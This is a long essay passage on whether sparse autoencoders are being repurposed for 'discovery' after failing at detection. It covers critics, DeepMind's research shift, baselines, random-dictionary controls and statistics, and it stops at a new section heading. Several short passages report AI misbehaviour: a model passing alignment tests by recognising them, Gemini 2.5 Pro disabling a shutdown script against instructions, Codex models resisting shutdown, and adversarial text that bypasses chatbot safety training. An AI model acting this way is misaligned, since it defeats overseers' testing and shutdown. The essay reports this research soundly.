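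Casper also wrote that he was "starting to wonder" how far "safety washing", or work that serves to make a company look responsible, explained the Anthropic team's agenda. He pointed to hand-picked examples, missing baselines and heavy promotion. He also mentioned a policy memo that dismissed safety advocates on the grounds that researchers had already solved interpretability. Commenters blamed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for that statement and noted that Anthropic's researchers had said publicly that much work remained. Casper called these points basically fair, but still thought sweeping claims in Anthropic's papers contributed to the misunderstanding.

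His evidence supports the charge of overselling better than the charge about motives, which he presented only as a suspicion. He also wrote ten months before DeepMind published its negative results, so he could not have been criticising what defenders said afterwards. In the same post, he called it "very possible" that SAEs could help people find useful clues about models. So a prominent sceptic had allowed for something like the discovery use before the failures, which makes it harder to argue that defenders invented it to rescue the method.

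In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie criticised Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might make AI safer. He objected that interpretability is used to pursue too many goals at once, and that it would be better to work on each goal directly. His concern was efficiency, but a long list also makes a field hard to refute, because nineteen justifications remain when one fails. In the fourteenth entry, Nanda asks, perhaps jokingly, whether interpretability needs such a justification.

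Segerie also wrote that people grade interpretability results "on their own curve". His example was a 2023 paper on text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training. The researchers found this text without interpreting anything inside the models. He thought AI safety researchers would have celebrated wildly if an interpretability team had found the same attacks by studying a model's internals. This is a thought experiment, so it illustrates his suspicion without testing it. But the lenient grading he describes would allow a repurposed method to look successful.

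His short assessment of CCS was similar. He wrote that it barely beat the model's ordinary next-word predictions and that its inventors had not compared it with fine-tuning, but he conceded that a similar technique might one day reveal when an autonomous agent's statements don't match the information it holds internally. He had warned readers that he had erred towards overly strong claims. He has since said that SAEs worked better than he expected, though he still leans towards thinking that the field overhypes its results.

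*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, 2025) describes a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model's decision. Researchers later replaced layers of the model with random values and found that some of these maps barely changed, so those maps could not have been showing what the model had learned. SAEs are the latest in the series. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that attention to this research should depend on its track record and not primarily on the "sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

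That remark concerns who directs the field's attention, and the article does not discuss why anyone now recommends SAEs for discovery. The history it gives is also of one method replacing another, whereas repurposing gives one method a series of uses. Hendrycks and Hiscott also have a stake in a method. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, and they write that "we have used" it. If such a stake were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit theirs too.

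### Whether the claim has shrunk

The charge assumes that defenders have retreated from an earlier, larger claim. For CCS, even this is in dispute. Fabien Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), compared what Burns had written about the method with new measurements. Burns had hypothesized that a language model would represent only a few truth-like features, in which case a little extra information would be enough to pick out the one that matched the model's beliefs.

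Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. He found at least twenty directions with similar accuracy on most of the datasets. Combinations of these directions often also worked, so he estimated that identifying the right one would take at least twenty bits of information, enough to distinguish about a million candidates. One of the inventors of CCS replied that they "definitely weren't claiming to find a uniquely good direction".

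Both accounts can be accurate. Burns offered the idea as a hypothesis, and the original paper did not test whether the direction was unique. Roger thought that people had got "a bit carried away" with the paper's results. If he was right, readers added part of the claim that attracted attention, and the inventors never had to withdraw that part.

The people with the most reason to protect SAEs did not do so. Smith and colleagues work at DeepMind, which had released Gemma Scope, yet they published the failure themselves. So did Subhash and Josh, who had hoped for the opposite result. Peng and colleagues had earlier used SAEs to generate hypotheses, so they had no detection failures of their own to excuse, although they do have an interest in the success of hypothesis generation. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that interpretability researchers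 are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Such pressure, or money already spent, could make anyone defensive, but neither shows why a particular person made a particular argument.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

In medicine, one way of rescuing a disappointing result is called outcome switching. Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers are supposed to name a primary outcome, the measurement by which they will judge the treatment. They usually record many other measurements too, and a few may look good by luck. Researchers switch outcomes when they publish a different primary outcome from the one they planned, usually without telling readers.

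*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols of 102 Danish trials with their published articles. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. For measures of whether the treatment worked, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high when the result was statistically significant. When asked whether they had left any outcomes out, 42 of the 49 researchers who answered said no, despite clear evidence that they had.

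An SAE's main aim resembles a clinical trial's primary outcome, and success at discovery resembles a favourable result on another measure. The important difference is that Peng and colleagues openly discuss the negative results at length. They also advised against using SAEs to act on known concepts in the title of their preprint, so readers could tell that discovery was a different task from the one on which SAEs had failed.

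Being open about a method's new use avoids deception, but selection can still bias the results. If researchers try a method on many tasks and recommend it for the one where it did best, its results on that task will tend to look better than they should. Medical researchers treat an unplanned finding like this as a hypothesis for the next trial. Interpretability has no public register of aims, so people can disagree afterwards about what a method was for. Casper's ten predictions are a rough substitute because, before the paper appeared, he wrote down what would count as progress.

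### A drug that failed at its first use

Defenders of repurposing can also appeal to medicine. In the early 1990s, Pfizer tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The results were disappointing, but some men in the early trials reported erections. Pfizer then ran new trials in men with erectile dysfunction. In one, which Irwin Goldstein and colleagues reported in *Oral Sildenafil in the Treatment of Erectile Dysfunction* (1998), 69% of attempts at intercourse succeeded among men taking the drug, compared with 22% among men taking a placebo. American regulators approved sildenafil for erectile dysfunction that year under the name Viagra. In 2005, after a further trial, they approved it for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs.

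Pfizer had an obvious financial motive to find another use for a failed drug, but that motive did not affect whether the drug worked. The men's reports were not enough to show that the drug worked, but they gave the company a reason to run a trial. Similarly, the question-mark latent that Smith and colleagues noticed in a failed experiment gives researchers a reason to test how well SAEs find flaws in data.

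Sildenafil is famous because its new use succeeded, but plausible new uses for other drugs have failed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many doctors hoped that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine would help patients. In RECOVERY, a large British trial, 27% of the hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received only the usual care.

Sceptics and defenders can both conclude from these cases that a defender's motives do not settle whether a method is valuable, that a new use needs its own test, and that passing this test doesn't reverse the old result. Sildenafil's success did nothing for people with angina, and an SAE that explains why people click on headlines is no better at detecting harmful prompts.

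## The case for keeping the tool and cutting the research

People who agree that SAEs are useful for discovery can still disagree about how much research the method deserves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose position is between those of the defenders and the sceptics, still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody expected but gives low priority to research on improving them.

### The decision of March 2025

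Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced this change in the post that reported their probing experiment. They planned instead to compare models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before they answer. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs, but wrote that SAEs were not useless. They were particularly keen on SAEs for exploratory debugging, in which a researcher facing a puzzling failure looks through the active latents for ideas about its cause.

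Peng and colleagues cite the announcement as an example of pessimism about SAEs and contrast it with other researchers' optimism about new applications. DeepMind's team held both attitudes. They thought the community's large investment made most sense if SAEs could transform everything else interpretability researchers want to do. A tool that helps only occasionally doesn't justify the same investment, but it may still be well worth using, especially once somebody has paid to train it.

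The two judgements are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a year of SAE research has a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough worth 1,000, and the best alternative project is worth 30. The research has an expected value of 100, so the team should do it. If disappointing results reduce the chance to 1%, the expected value falls to 10 and the team should switch to the alternative. Debugging with an existing SAE may be worth 5 and take effort worth 1, so the team should keep doing it in either case.

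The argument holds only if a breakthrough has become much less likely. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, they should already make something new possible. They admitted that single results were difficult to interpret, because "we have a hammer and are looking for a nail". A single success or failure may reflect how well the chosen task happened to suit the method. They found their own probing results disheartening, but not enough to justify changing direction without the failures that other groups had reported.

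### Nanda's reasons

In his exchange with Marks, Nanda based his change of mind on three reasons together: SAEs had failed at practical tasks, they had defects of their own, and their few successes were narrow.

The failures included unlearning, as well as probing in DeepMind's experiment and under other difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. The table uses invented examples to explain the defects Nanda listed.

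| Defect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | A general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent has taken over | The "dog" latent is silent on poodles because "poodle" has its own latent |
| Composition | One latent stands for a combination of concepts that would be more useful apart | A latent responds only to angry letters about banks |
| Missing features | The dictionary has no latent for a concept that the model represents | No latent responds to sarcasm |
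| Low sensitivity | A latent is silent on many texts that fit its label | The "refund request" latent misses half of the refund requests |

Smith and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues as an example of a contrived success. That work used fairly simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern programmers use to search text), which an SAE probably captures easily.

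Nanda's first and third reasons overlap, since both amount to the claim that SAEs rarely beat the alternatives. The defects, which also matter for discovery, are more independent evidence because they would exist even if there were no competing method.

The importance of the third reason depends on what interpretability is for. Nanda leaned towards thinking that discovery should be the field's central focus, but he was unsure. Anyone confident of this will not be troubled that the successes are mostly in discovery. Nanda also said that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved.

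### SAEs as a kind of clustering

In a comment on the exchange, a member of the team grouped SAEs with unsupervised learning techniques such as clustering and no longer expected them to reveal the "true representational directions" that a model uses. Marks mostly agreed, and in his reply he called SAEs "fancy clustering". The team member thought the comparison explained both the uses and the weaknesses of SAEs. Clustering gives a quick first impression of unfamiliar data, but it often leaves things out or draws boundaries in odd places. Once clustering has suggested a hypothesis, a supervised method, which learns from labelled examples, will probably work better.

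The comparison also affects how much effort and compute to put into SAEs. Someone looking for a model's one true set of concepts has reason to keep improving the dictionary, but someone who wants a rough grouping can use any method that is good enough and takes little compute. Smith and colleagues accordingly suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, or for other clustering methods with similar effects.

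In March 2025, the team member thought it was still unclear whether SAEs were better than other techniques even for generating hypotheses. Researchers can use black-box techniques, which rely only on a model's inputs and outputs, with limited access to the model and without training an SAE first. These techniques often explained a model's behaviour well enough, although this might stop being true of future models.

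### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 the team applied similar reasoning to its research as a whole. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets aside the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that this most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Under the new programme, a project has a "North Star", meaning an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only when those fail. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. It also lists Josh Engels, who co-led the probing test on 113 datasets, among the people who wrote DeepMind's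 programme.

The team uses its own work on SAEs to show what happens without a good proxy task. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error implied about what SAEs could do. The team says it learned far more by testing them on practical tasks. It now calls SAEs a powerful tool for "unsupervised discovery", but if researchers already know what they want to study, it advises them to build a dataset for it instead.

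Its main example of a simple method succeeding comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Part of the rise could in principle have come from misaligned concepts mixed into that direction, though DeepMind's team doubts it. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it, although DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make such a task easier. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

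Awareness of being tested is a concept the researchers named in advance, so this result repeats the earlier failures in steering. There is less evidence on discovery. Google DeepMind credits SAEs and closely related methods with three findings: that models represent whether they know facts about an entity, that one model had a hidden goal researchers had trained into it, and that models plan ahead. It does not compare the SAEs with a black-box method on any of the three.

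When the team itself investigated a worrying behaviour, a black-box method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment where it could disable a script that would shut it down, and it sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. To test this explanation, they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model then always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

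The team therefore praised SAEs as discovery tools more strongly in December than its member had in March, without a new comparison to support the stronger claim. A powerful tool can still be no better than a simpler one, so researchers whose policy is to try the simplest method first need to know whether SAEs outperform simpler methods.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind suggests SAEs as one of several ways to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, alongside training data attribution, which traces behaviour to training examples, and patchscopes, which use a language model to describe activations in words. The team also recommends SAEs for finding patterns in large datasets. It cites Jiang and colleagues, who ran open models on responses written by Grok-4 and other leading chatbots, applied SAEs to the open models' activations, and found Grok-4 unusually cautious. They needed no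 access to Grok-4's internals, so limited access is less of an obstacle to this use of SAEs than the team member's comment implied. Three weeks after the two posts, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a sequel to its public collection of SAEs.

### Whether the results count against interpretability as a whole

Marks agreed with many of Nanda's reasons, but he argued that some should lower people's confidence in all of interpretability. He asked what had beaten the SAE in each case. Defects such as poor reconstruction count only against SAEs. If a linear probe reveals an accidental pattern in a dataset as well as an SAE does, then credit given to one interpretability method should go to another. But someone who uses a probe only to classify texts, without examining the direction it learned, is not doing interpretability in Marks's sense. By this standard, the dense probe's success at detecting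 harmful intent suggests that the task didn't need interpretability.

Marks drew a similar lesson from an exercise in which researchers looked for a model's hidden goal. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs for searching the training data. He mainly concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

Arthur Conmy, a member of DeepMind's team, agreed with most of this and had moved away from mechanistic interpretability in his own work. He still thought SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them. The two views are compatible, because a field can be worth less than people hoped while one method within it gets too much of the effort.

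The team accepts much of Marks's point in its December programme. Its scope now includes any work that uses a model's internals or tries to understand its behaviour, including reading the model's written reasoning. The team argues that interpretability researchers' skills transfer to these problems. A sceptic could call this another case of repurposing, this time of the researchers. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the combination of familiar interpretability tools and success measured on practical tasks "quietly broken". But the rule of trying simple methods first makes it harder to protect a favourite tool, because researchers who follow it will give up SAEs whenever a prompt is enough.

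### Whether the cut came too soon

The opposite objection is that SAEs may have failed because of faults that more research could repair. Smith and colleagues concede that fundamental and fixable flaws are extremely hard to tell apart, and some of their own work shows why. Many SAEs contain latents that are active on a large share of all tokens and often seem to have no clear meaning. One common training penalty counts the active latents on each token. If fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the average penalty is proportional to

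f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …

This sum depends only on the total, so training has little reason to avoid a few very active latents as long as others are rarely active. The team added a term that grows with the square of each frequency, which makes latent i contribute

fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀

where f₀ sets how frequent a latent must be before the extra term dominates. Take f₀ = 0.1. A latent active on 40% of tokens contributes 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0. Four latents active on 10% each contribute 0.2 apiece, or 0.8 together, although the original penalty is 0.4 in both cases.

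The change removed most of the very active latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. But Smith and colleagues acknowledged that training could lower the new penalty without solving the problem, by splitting one meaningless latent into four. They also doubted whether they should remove very active latents at all, since some might represent something real that nobody has yet interpreted.

Other repairs have been more encouraging. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs, which make a fairly small change to the training loss and seem to have substantially reduced absorption and composition, two of the defects on Nanda's list. Some failures may also come from the labels. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recounts that Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs with automatic labelling seemed to work about as well on models with random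 weights as on trained ones. agarriga takes this mostly as evidence that automatic labelling is still poor, although the result looks damning for SAEs because a random model has learned no concepts. agarriga expects labels to improve as the AI systems that write them do.

Jørgensen and Hansen's steering results support this more hopeful reading, since much of the improvement seems to have come from better labels. The results also fit DeepMind's advice, because the gains came from existing SAEs, while newer designs had barely improved the probing results on the 113 datasets. Smith and colleagues still wanted some SAE research, with less effort on small improvements in reconstruction and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks and whether the causes can be fixed.

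The strongest reason to continue the research is that SAEs still miss concepts. Google DeepMind notes that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error, and that this error shows no sign of disappearing. If the value of SAEs lies in discovery, research that filled these gaps would make them better at the use the team itself recommends.

A commenter on the December post objected more broadly to choosing research by its expected payoff. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse by considering only plans likely to work within ten years. The team agrees that part of the field should pursue such open-ended work, but expects it to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it. The team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

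The risk of cutting SAE research depends on how many teams do it. One team can stop with little harm to the field if others keep working on the known defects. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs after significant progress on those defects, but that progress would have to come mostly from researchers who had kept working on SAEs.

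## What a repurposed method should have to beat

Defenders and critics of SAEs can interpret the same discovery result differently, partly because they have not agreed on what counts as success. Detection was easier to judge because every dataset had known answers and linear probes were an obvious baseline. A discovery task may have neither, so researchers have to design the test themselves, and a defender can easily make it too lenient unintentionally.

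### A fair comparison, step by step

Suppose a company has 10,000 messages from subscribers, knows who later cancelled, and wants to learn what in the messages predicts cancellation. Someone suggests using an SAE to find latents that are more active in the messages of people who cancelled, then labeling each one.

The company should first describe the task without mentioning the method. Only an SAE can "find latents that separate the two groups", so no other method could beat it at that task. The task "list 20 statements about a message that predict whether its sender will cancel" allows any method, including having a person spend an afternoon on it.

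A repurposed method should have to beat the strongest simple alternative. Here that is probably a language model that reads fifty messages from each group and lists the differences, but the right choice depends on the task. In the LessWrong discussion where Marks set out his objections, another participant recalled experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified text very well but gave directions that were useless for steering. In those experiments, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's worked for both classification and steering. A steering test that used the best classifier as its baseline would therefore have been too easy to pass. For CCS, the alternative that mattered was principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most.

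Both methods should see the same messages, propose the same number of statements and get similar help from language models, which an SAE needs for its labels. Even identical treatment can favor one method. The Anthropic study that reported a win for SAE probes took the highest value over the whole prompt, both for each latent and for each number in the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this suits an SAE much better, because its latents are supposed to mean something individually, while the individual numbers in raw activations usually don't. Their fairer baseline learned how much weight to give each token. They also mention work by Gallifant and colleagues, in which improved SAE probes beat baselines that could use only a single token. They conclude that researchers should put as much effort into the baseline as into the SAE.

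The company should generate the statements from one part of the data and score them on another. Whoever marks which messages fit a statement should not know which method produced it.

If the SAE wins, the SAE itself may not be the reason, because the company's pipeline also includes a language model that writes labels and a statistical test that picks the best latents. The company can check by replacing the latents with ordinary clusters of similar messages and keeping everything else the same. If the list of statements is just as good, the win came from the rest of the pipeline.

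The last step is to keep the SAE but randomise what it has learned. A dictionary with 70,000 entries will contain some that match cancellations by chance, and a language model asked what a few texts have in common will usually produce an answer. A random dictionary of the same size shows how much of the result comes from size and chance.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers have run this last check in two ways. One is to randomise the language model and train an ordinary SAE on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights, so the resulting model had learned nothing about language.

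The researchers took 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model label them, then use each label to judge which highlighted words had really activated the latent. Measured by AUROC, the labels for the largest random model were about as accurate as those for the trained one, although the gap was wider for small models. Labels could still fail this test, since they did little better than chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word.

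The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. One responded to "small" and another to "tasks". These latents are easy to label correctly, which explains the good scores.

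The consequences depend on the new use. Our subscription company wants useful groups of messages and need not care whether a language model learned them. If a random model gives equally good groups, the company has found a cheaper tool. The same result would be much worse for someone auditing a model for hidden faults, because latents that appear without training reveal nothing about what training did to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction by grading claims about a feature, from its mere presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. An accurate label can't support claims near the top, which require an experiment that changes the feature and measures the effect on the model's behaviour.

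The second way is to leave the language model alone and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such versions on Gemma 2 2B. In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary's directions were random and training could not change them. In the frozen-encoder version, random numbers largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the soft-frozen version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

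In the summary, the random versions scored 0.87 on label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The table gives fuller results for one SAE design at one layer.

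| Version | Explained variance | Detection with one latent | Detection with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for detection and the 0.73 for editing come from different random versions, and no single version did well at both. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection, so the soft-frozen version lost more than a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over chance. Across both language models the team tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. The claim that random SAEs match trained ones is therefore too strong.

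The random versions had also learned a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

0.8 × (random part) + 0.6 × (learned part)

which leaves plenty of room for training. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which shrinks the learned part to about 0.31. Detection with one latent then fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. That supports their main conclusion, which is that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features. They describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and not a verdict on the method.

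Training makes a clearer difference when SAEs are compared with an entirely untrained dictionary. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a paper on predicting clinical trials, built such a dictionary by multiplying a model's activations by a random matrix, then compared equal numbers of SAE features and random ones. The SAE features scored 46% on interpretability against 20% for the random ones in one comparison, and 38% against 16% in another. So training seems to make an SAE's features easier to interpret. The frozen SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested may have done so well because training still adjusted half of each.

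A random dictionary can also be good enough for the task. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning by recording which latents tended to be active together. A random dictionary detected the effect of fine-tuning as well as a trained SAE did. The effect is real, but detecting it is not evidence that what the SAE learned is useful. For that, the SAE would have to help someone describe the change in words.

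The kind of random control matters too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines claims about how models explain themselves, uses two. One replaces the direction under study with a random direction typical of the model's activations. The other shuffles the training labels and repeats the entire procedure. Shuffling was the stricter test because it shows what the procedure produces when there is nothing to find. Our company could run the shuffling test by randomly reassigning the cancellations among its customers and rerunning the whole pipeline. If the shuffled data yield as many confirmed statements as the real data, the original list is no better than chance.

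One random version is not enough to rule out luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating the comparison as a statistical test, in which researchers apply the same method to many randomised models and check whether the real result stands out. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because it ran thousands of tests without correcting for their number.) If what an SAE learned made no difference, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with k random versions. The chance that it came first would be

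1 / (k + 1)

The lowest p-value this comparison can give is 25% with three random versions and 5% with nineteen. Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit for repeated training runs. With four runs, the lowest p-value they could get this way was 20%, however large the effect looked.

### How easily a search finds a use

Someone who looks for a new use usually tries more than one. Suppose a team tests a method on 20 tasks, the method has no real advantage on any of them, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a win by luck. The chance that a given test correctly shows no win is 0.95. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one apparent win is

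1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the team has a 64% chance of finding at least one "use" for a useless method, and on average it will find one. The table shows how the chance grows with the number of tasks, and how it changes if the team counts only wins that repeat on new data.

| Tasks tried | Chance of at least one false win | Chance of at least one false win that repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
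| 5 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 92% | 11.8% |

If the team names one task in advance, only the first row applies, however many other tasks it tries afterwards. If it searches instead, repeating a successful test once brings the risk for 20 tasks back to about 5%. The figures are lower if the tests tend to succeed or fail together, as they might when they all use the same SAE. But a "task" here is any choice the team could have made differently, such as the layer or the number of latents, so the number of tries is often larger than it looks. Other teams' unpublished failures also count as tries.

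A win found by searching many tasks is still some evidence of a real advantage. Suppose the method has a real advantage on 2 of the 20 tasks, and the test detects a real advantage 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. The team can expect 1.6 true wins and 0.9 false ones, so 36% of the expected wins are false. If the team repeats the test once on each winning task and keeps only the wins that recur, it can expect 1.28 true wins and 0.045 false ones, which lowers the false share to about 3%.

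Chen and colleagues show how committing to a test in advance can limit what researchers claim. They registered an experiment to find out whether the changes they had measured reflected a different mechanism inside the model, and committed to running it at three settings. The pattern they were looking for reversed at two settings, and the experiment failed a quality check at the third, so they claim only that fine-tuning shifts the structure they measured. Their main result, for which they had also registered the measure, did repeat on a second model from another family.

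Neither remedy helps against a weak baseline. A method that beats a badly chosen baseline will probably beat it again on new data, because the first win wasn't luck. A better baseline exposed the problem with Anthropic's baseline for SAE probes, which repeating the original comparison would not have done.

### Objections to so strict a test

Discovery tasks often have no answer key, but methods can still be compared on them. Nobody has a full list of the reasons why people cancel subscriptions, but the company can check each proposed statement against new customers and compare how many from each method hold up. It can't measure how many good statements both methods missed. To measure that, researchers need cases where they have planted the answer themselves, for instance by training a known fault into a model, and planted answers may be easier to find than natural ones.

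The labels used to score a method can also be wrong, and this can hide a real advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or not. Many sentences where the latent's output didn't match the label were indeed ungrammatical. When the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the dataset's label in 25% of cases. An ordinary linear probe could also be used to find mislabelled sentences, so the discovery didn't require an SAE. But the latent did considerably better than the probe when the researchers tested them only on mislabelled sentences, with the vote as the correct answer.

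This may be the best argument in their paper for using SAEs. A probe learns from the labels, including the wrong ones, whereas a latent exists before anyone looks at the labels. But the advantage is narrower than it sounds. The latent and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse on those with correct labels. In earlier work, people who rechecked the dataset disagreed with only 13% of its labels, so some of the "errors" may be mistakes by the language models.

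Others object, reasonably, that a method can be useful without beating the baseline because it may find different things. The "quiver of arrows" design tested this for detection. In the difficult conditions, SAE probes scored best on the validation data for up to 40 of the 113 datasets, but they did not improve average performance.

A similar test for discovery has to allow for the extra effort of running a second method. Suppose prompting finds 12 true statements about cancellations and an SAE finds 10, of which 4 are new. Running the prompt again on different messages might also have found 3 new ones. The SAE's contribution is then one statement, and the company has to decide whether that is worth the effort of using it. An SAE that finds fewer true statements than prompting could still pass this test if it regularly finds ones that repeated prompting misses.

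The third objection is that young methods improve, so a strict test may lead people to abandon a good idea too early. Korznikov and colleagues' work on artificial data shows that design can make a large difference. TopK, a design from June 2024 that allows a fixed number of latents to be active at once, recovered 43% of the true features when some were much rarer than others, and nearly all of them when they were equally common. The three designs that did badly were all newer than TopK. But TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over to a real language model, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to fully trained ones.

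Baselines improve too, and the language models used for prompting have been improving quickly. A team that expects its method to overtake the baselines can predict when. That prediction may be a good reason to fund more research, but a company choosing a tool this month needs to know which works better now.

### What a strong baseline shows

Marks draws two possible lessons from cases where a simple baseline does as well as an SAE. One is that the SAE's success was less impressive than it seemed and gives less support to SAEs in particular, which is a reason to try other interpretability methods. The other is that interpretability of any kind beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people thought, which is a reason to do less interpretability or to look for harder problems.

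Researchers can run two baselines to tell which applies. One uses only text, such as a model's training data or its answers. The other applies a simpler method than an SAE to the model's activations, and somebody has to examine what it finds.

| Text-only baseline | Simpler method on activations | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Does as well as the SAE | Either result | The task needed no interpretability |
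| Does worse | Does as well as the SAE | Interpretability helped, but the SAE was not special |
| Does worse | Does worse | The SAE may have a real advantage |

Semantic search, which did well in the hidden-goal exercise, belongs in the first row. Probes that reveal accidental patterns in a dataset belong in the second, provided that no text-only method finds the same patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues give an example where one would have. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one latent separated the two fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe led the researchers to the same conclusion. Anyone who thought to count the last characters would also have found the pattern, without using a latent or a probe.

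In the third row, the SAE's advantage is unconfirmed until the researchers also compare the SAE with random versions of itself, because a large dictionary may beat both baselines merely by offering more candidates.

A baseline's success may also depend on how easy the example was. Marks concluded this when deleting gendered words worked well on the task he had used to demonstrate SHIFT. He still believes SHIFT could work where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted concept, and he knows of only one other technique that can be used in that situation. The results of Heap and colleagues suggest a way to choose a harder example. If an SAE trained on a random model can do the task, then latents that respond to single words are probably sufficient, and deleting words may well be too. A better test for SHIFT would use a bias that can't be identified from a short list of words.

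The second lesson may also stop holding, because future models may be harder to explain without access to their internals. A member of DeepMind's team raised this possibility in reply to Marks, and still considered interpretability worth pursuing because of it. He advised trying strong baselines on every new project, and getting excited only when interpretability helps with a problem those baselines can't solve.

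## Generating hypotheses from text data

Defenders of SAEs often cite hypothesis generation as the method's best new use, and most of the evidence comes from one paper. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared an SAE with three other methods and also tested their own method without the SAE. They later wrote the position paper on discovery, so they have a stake in the result.

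### From a latent to a tested hypothesis

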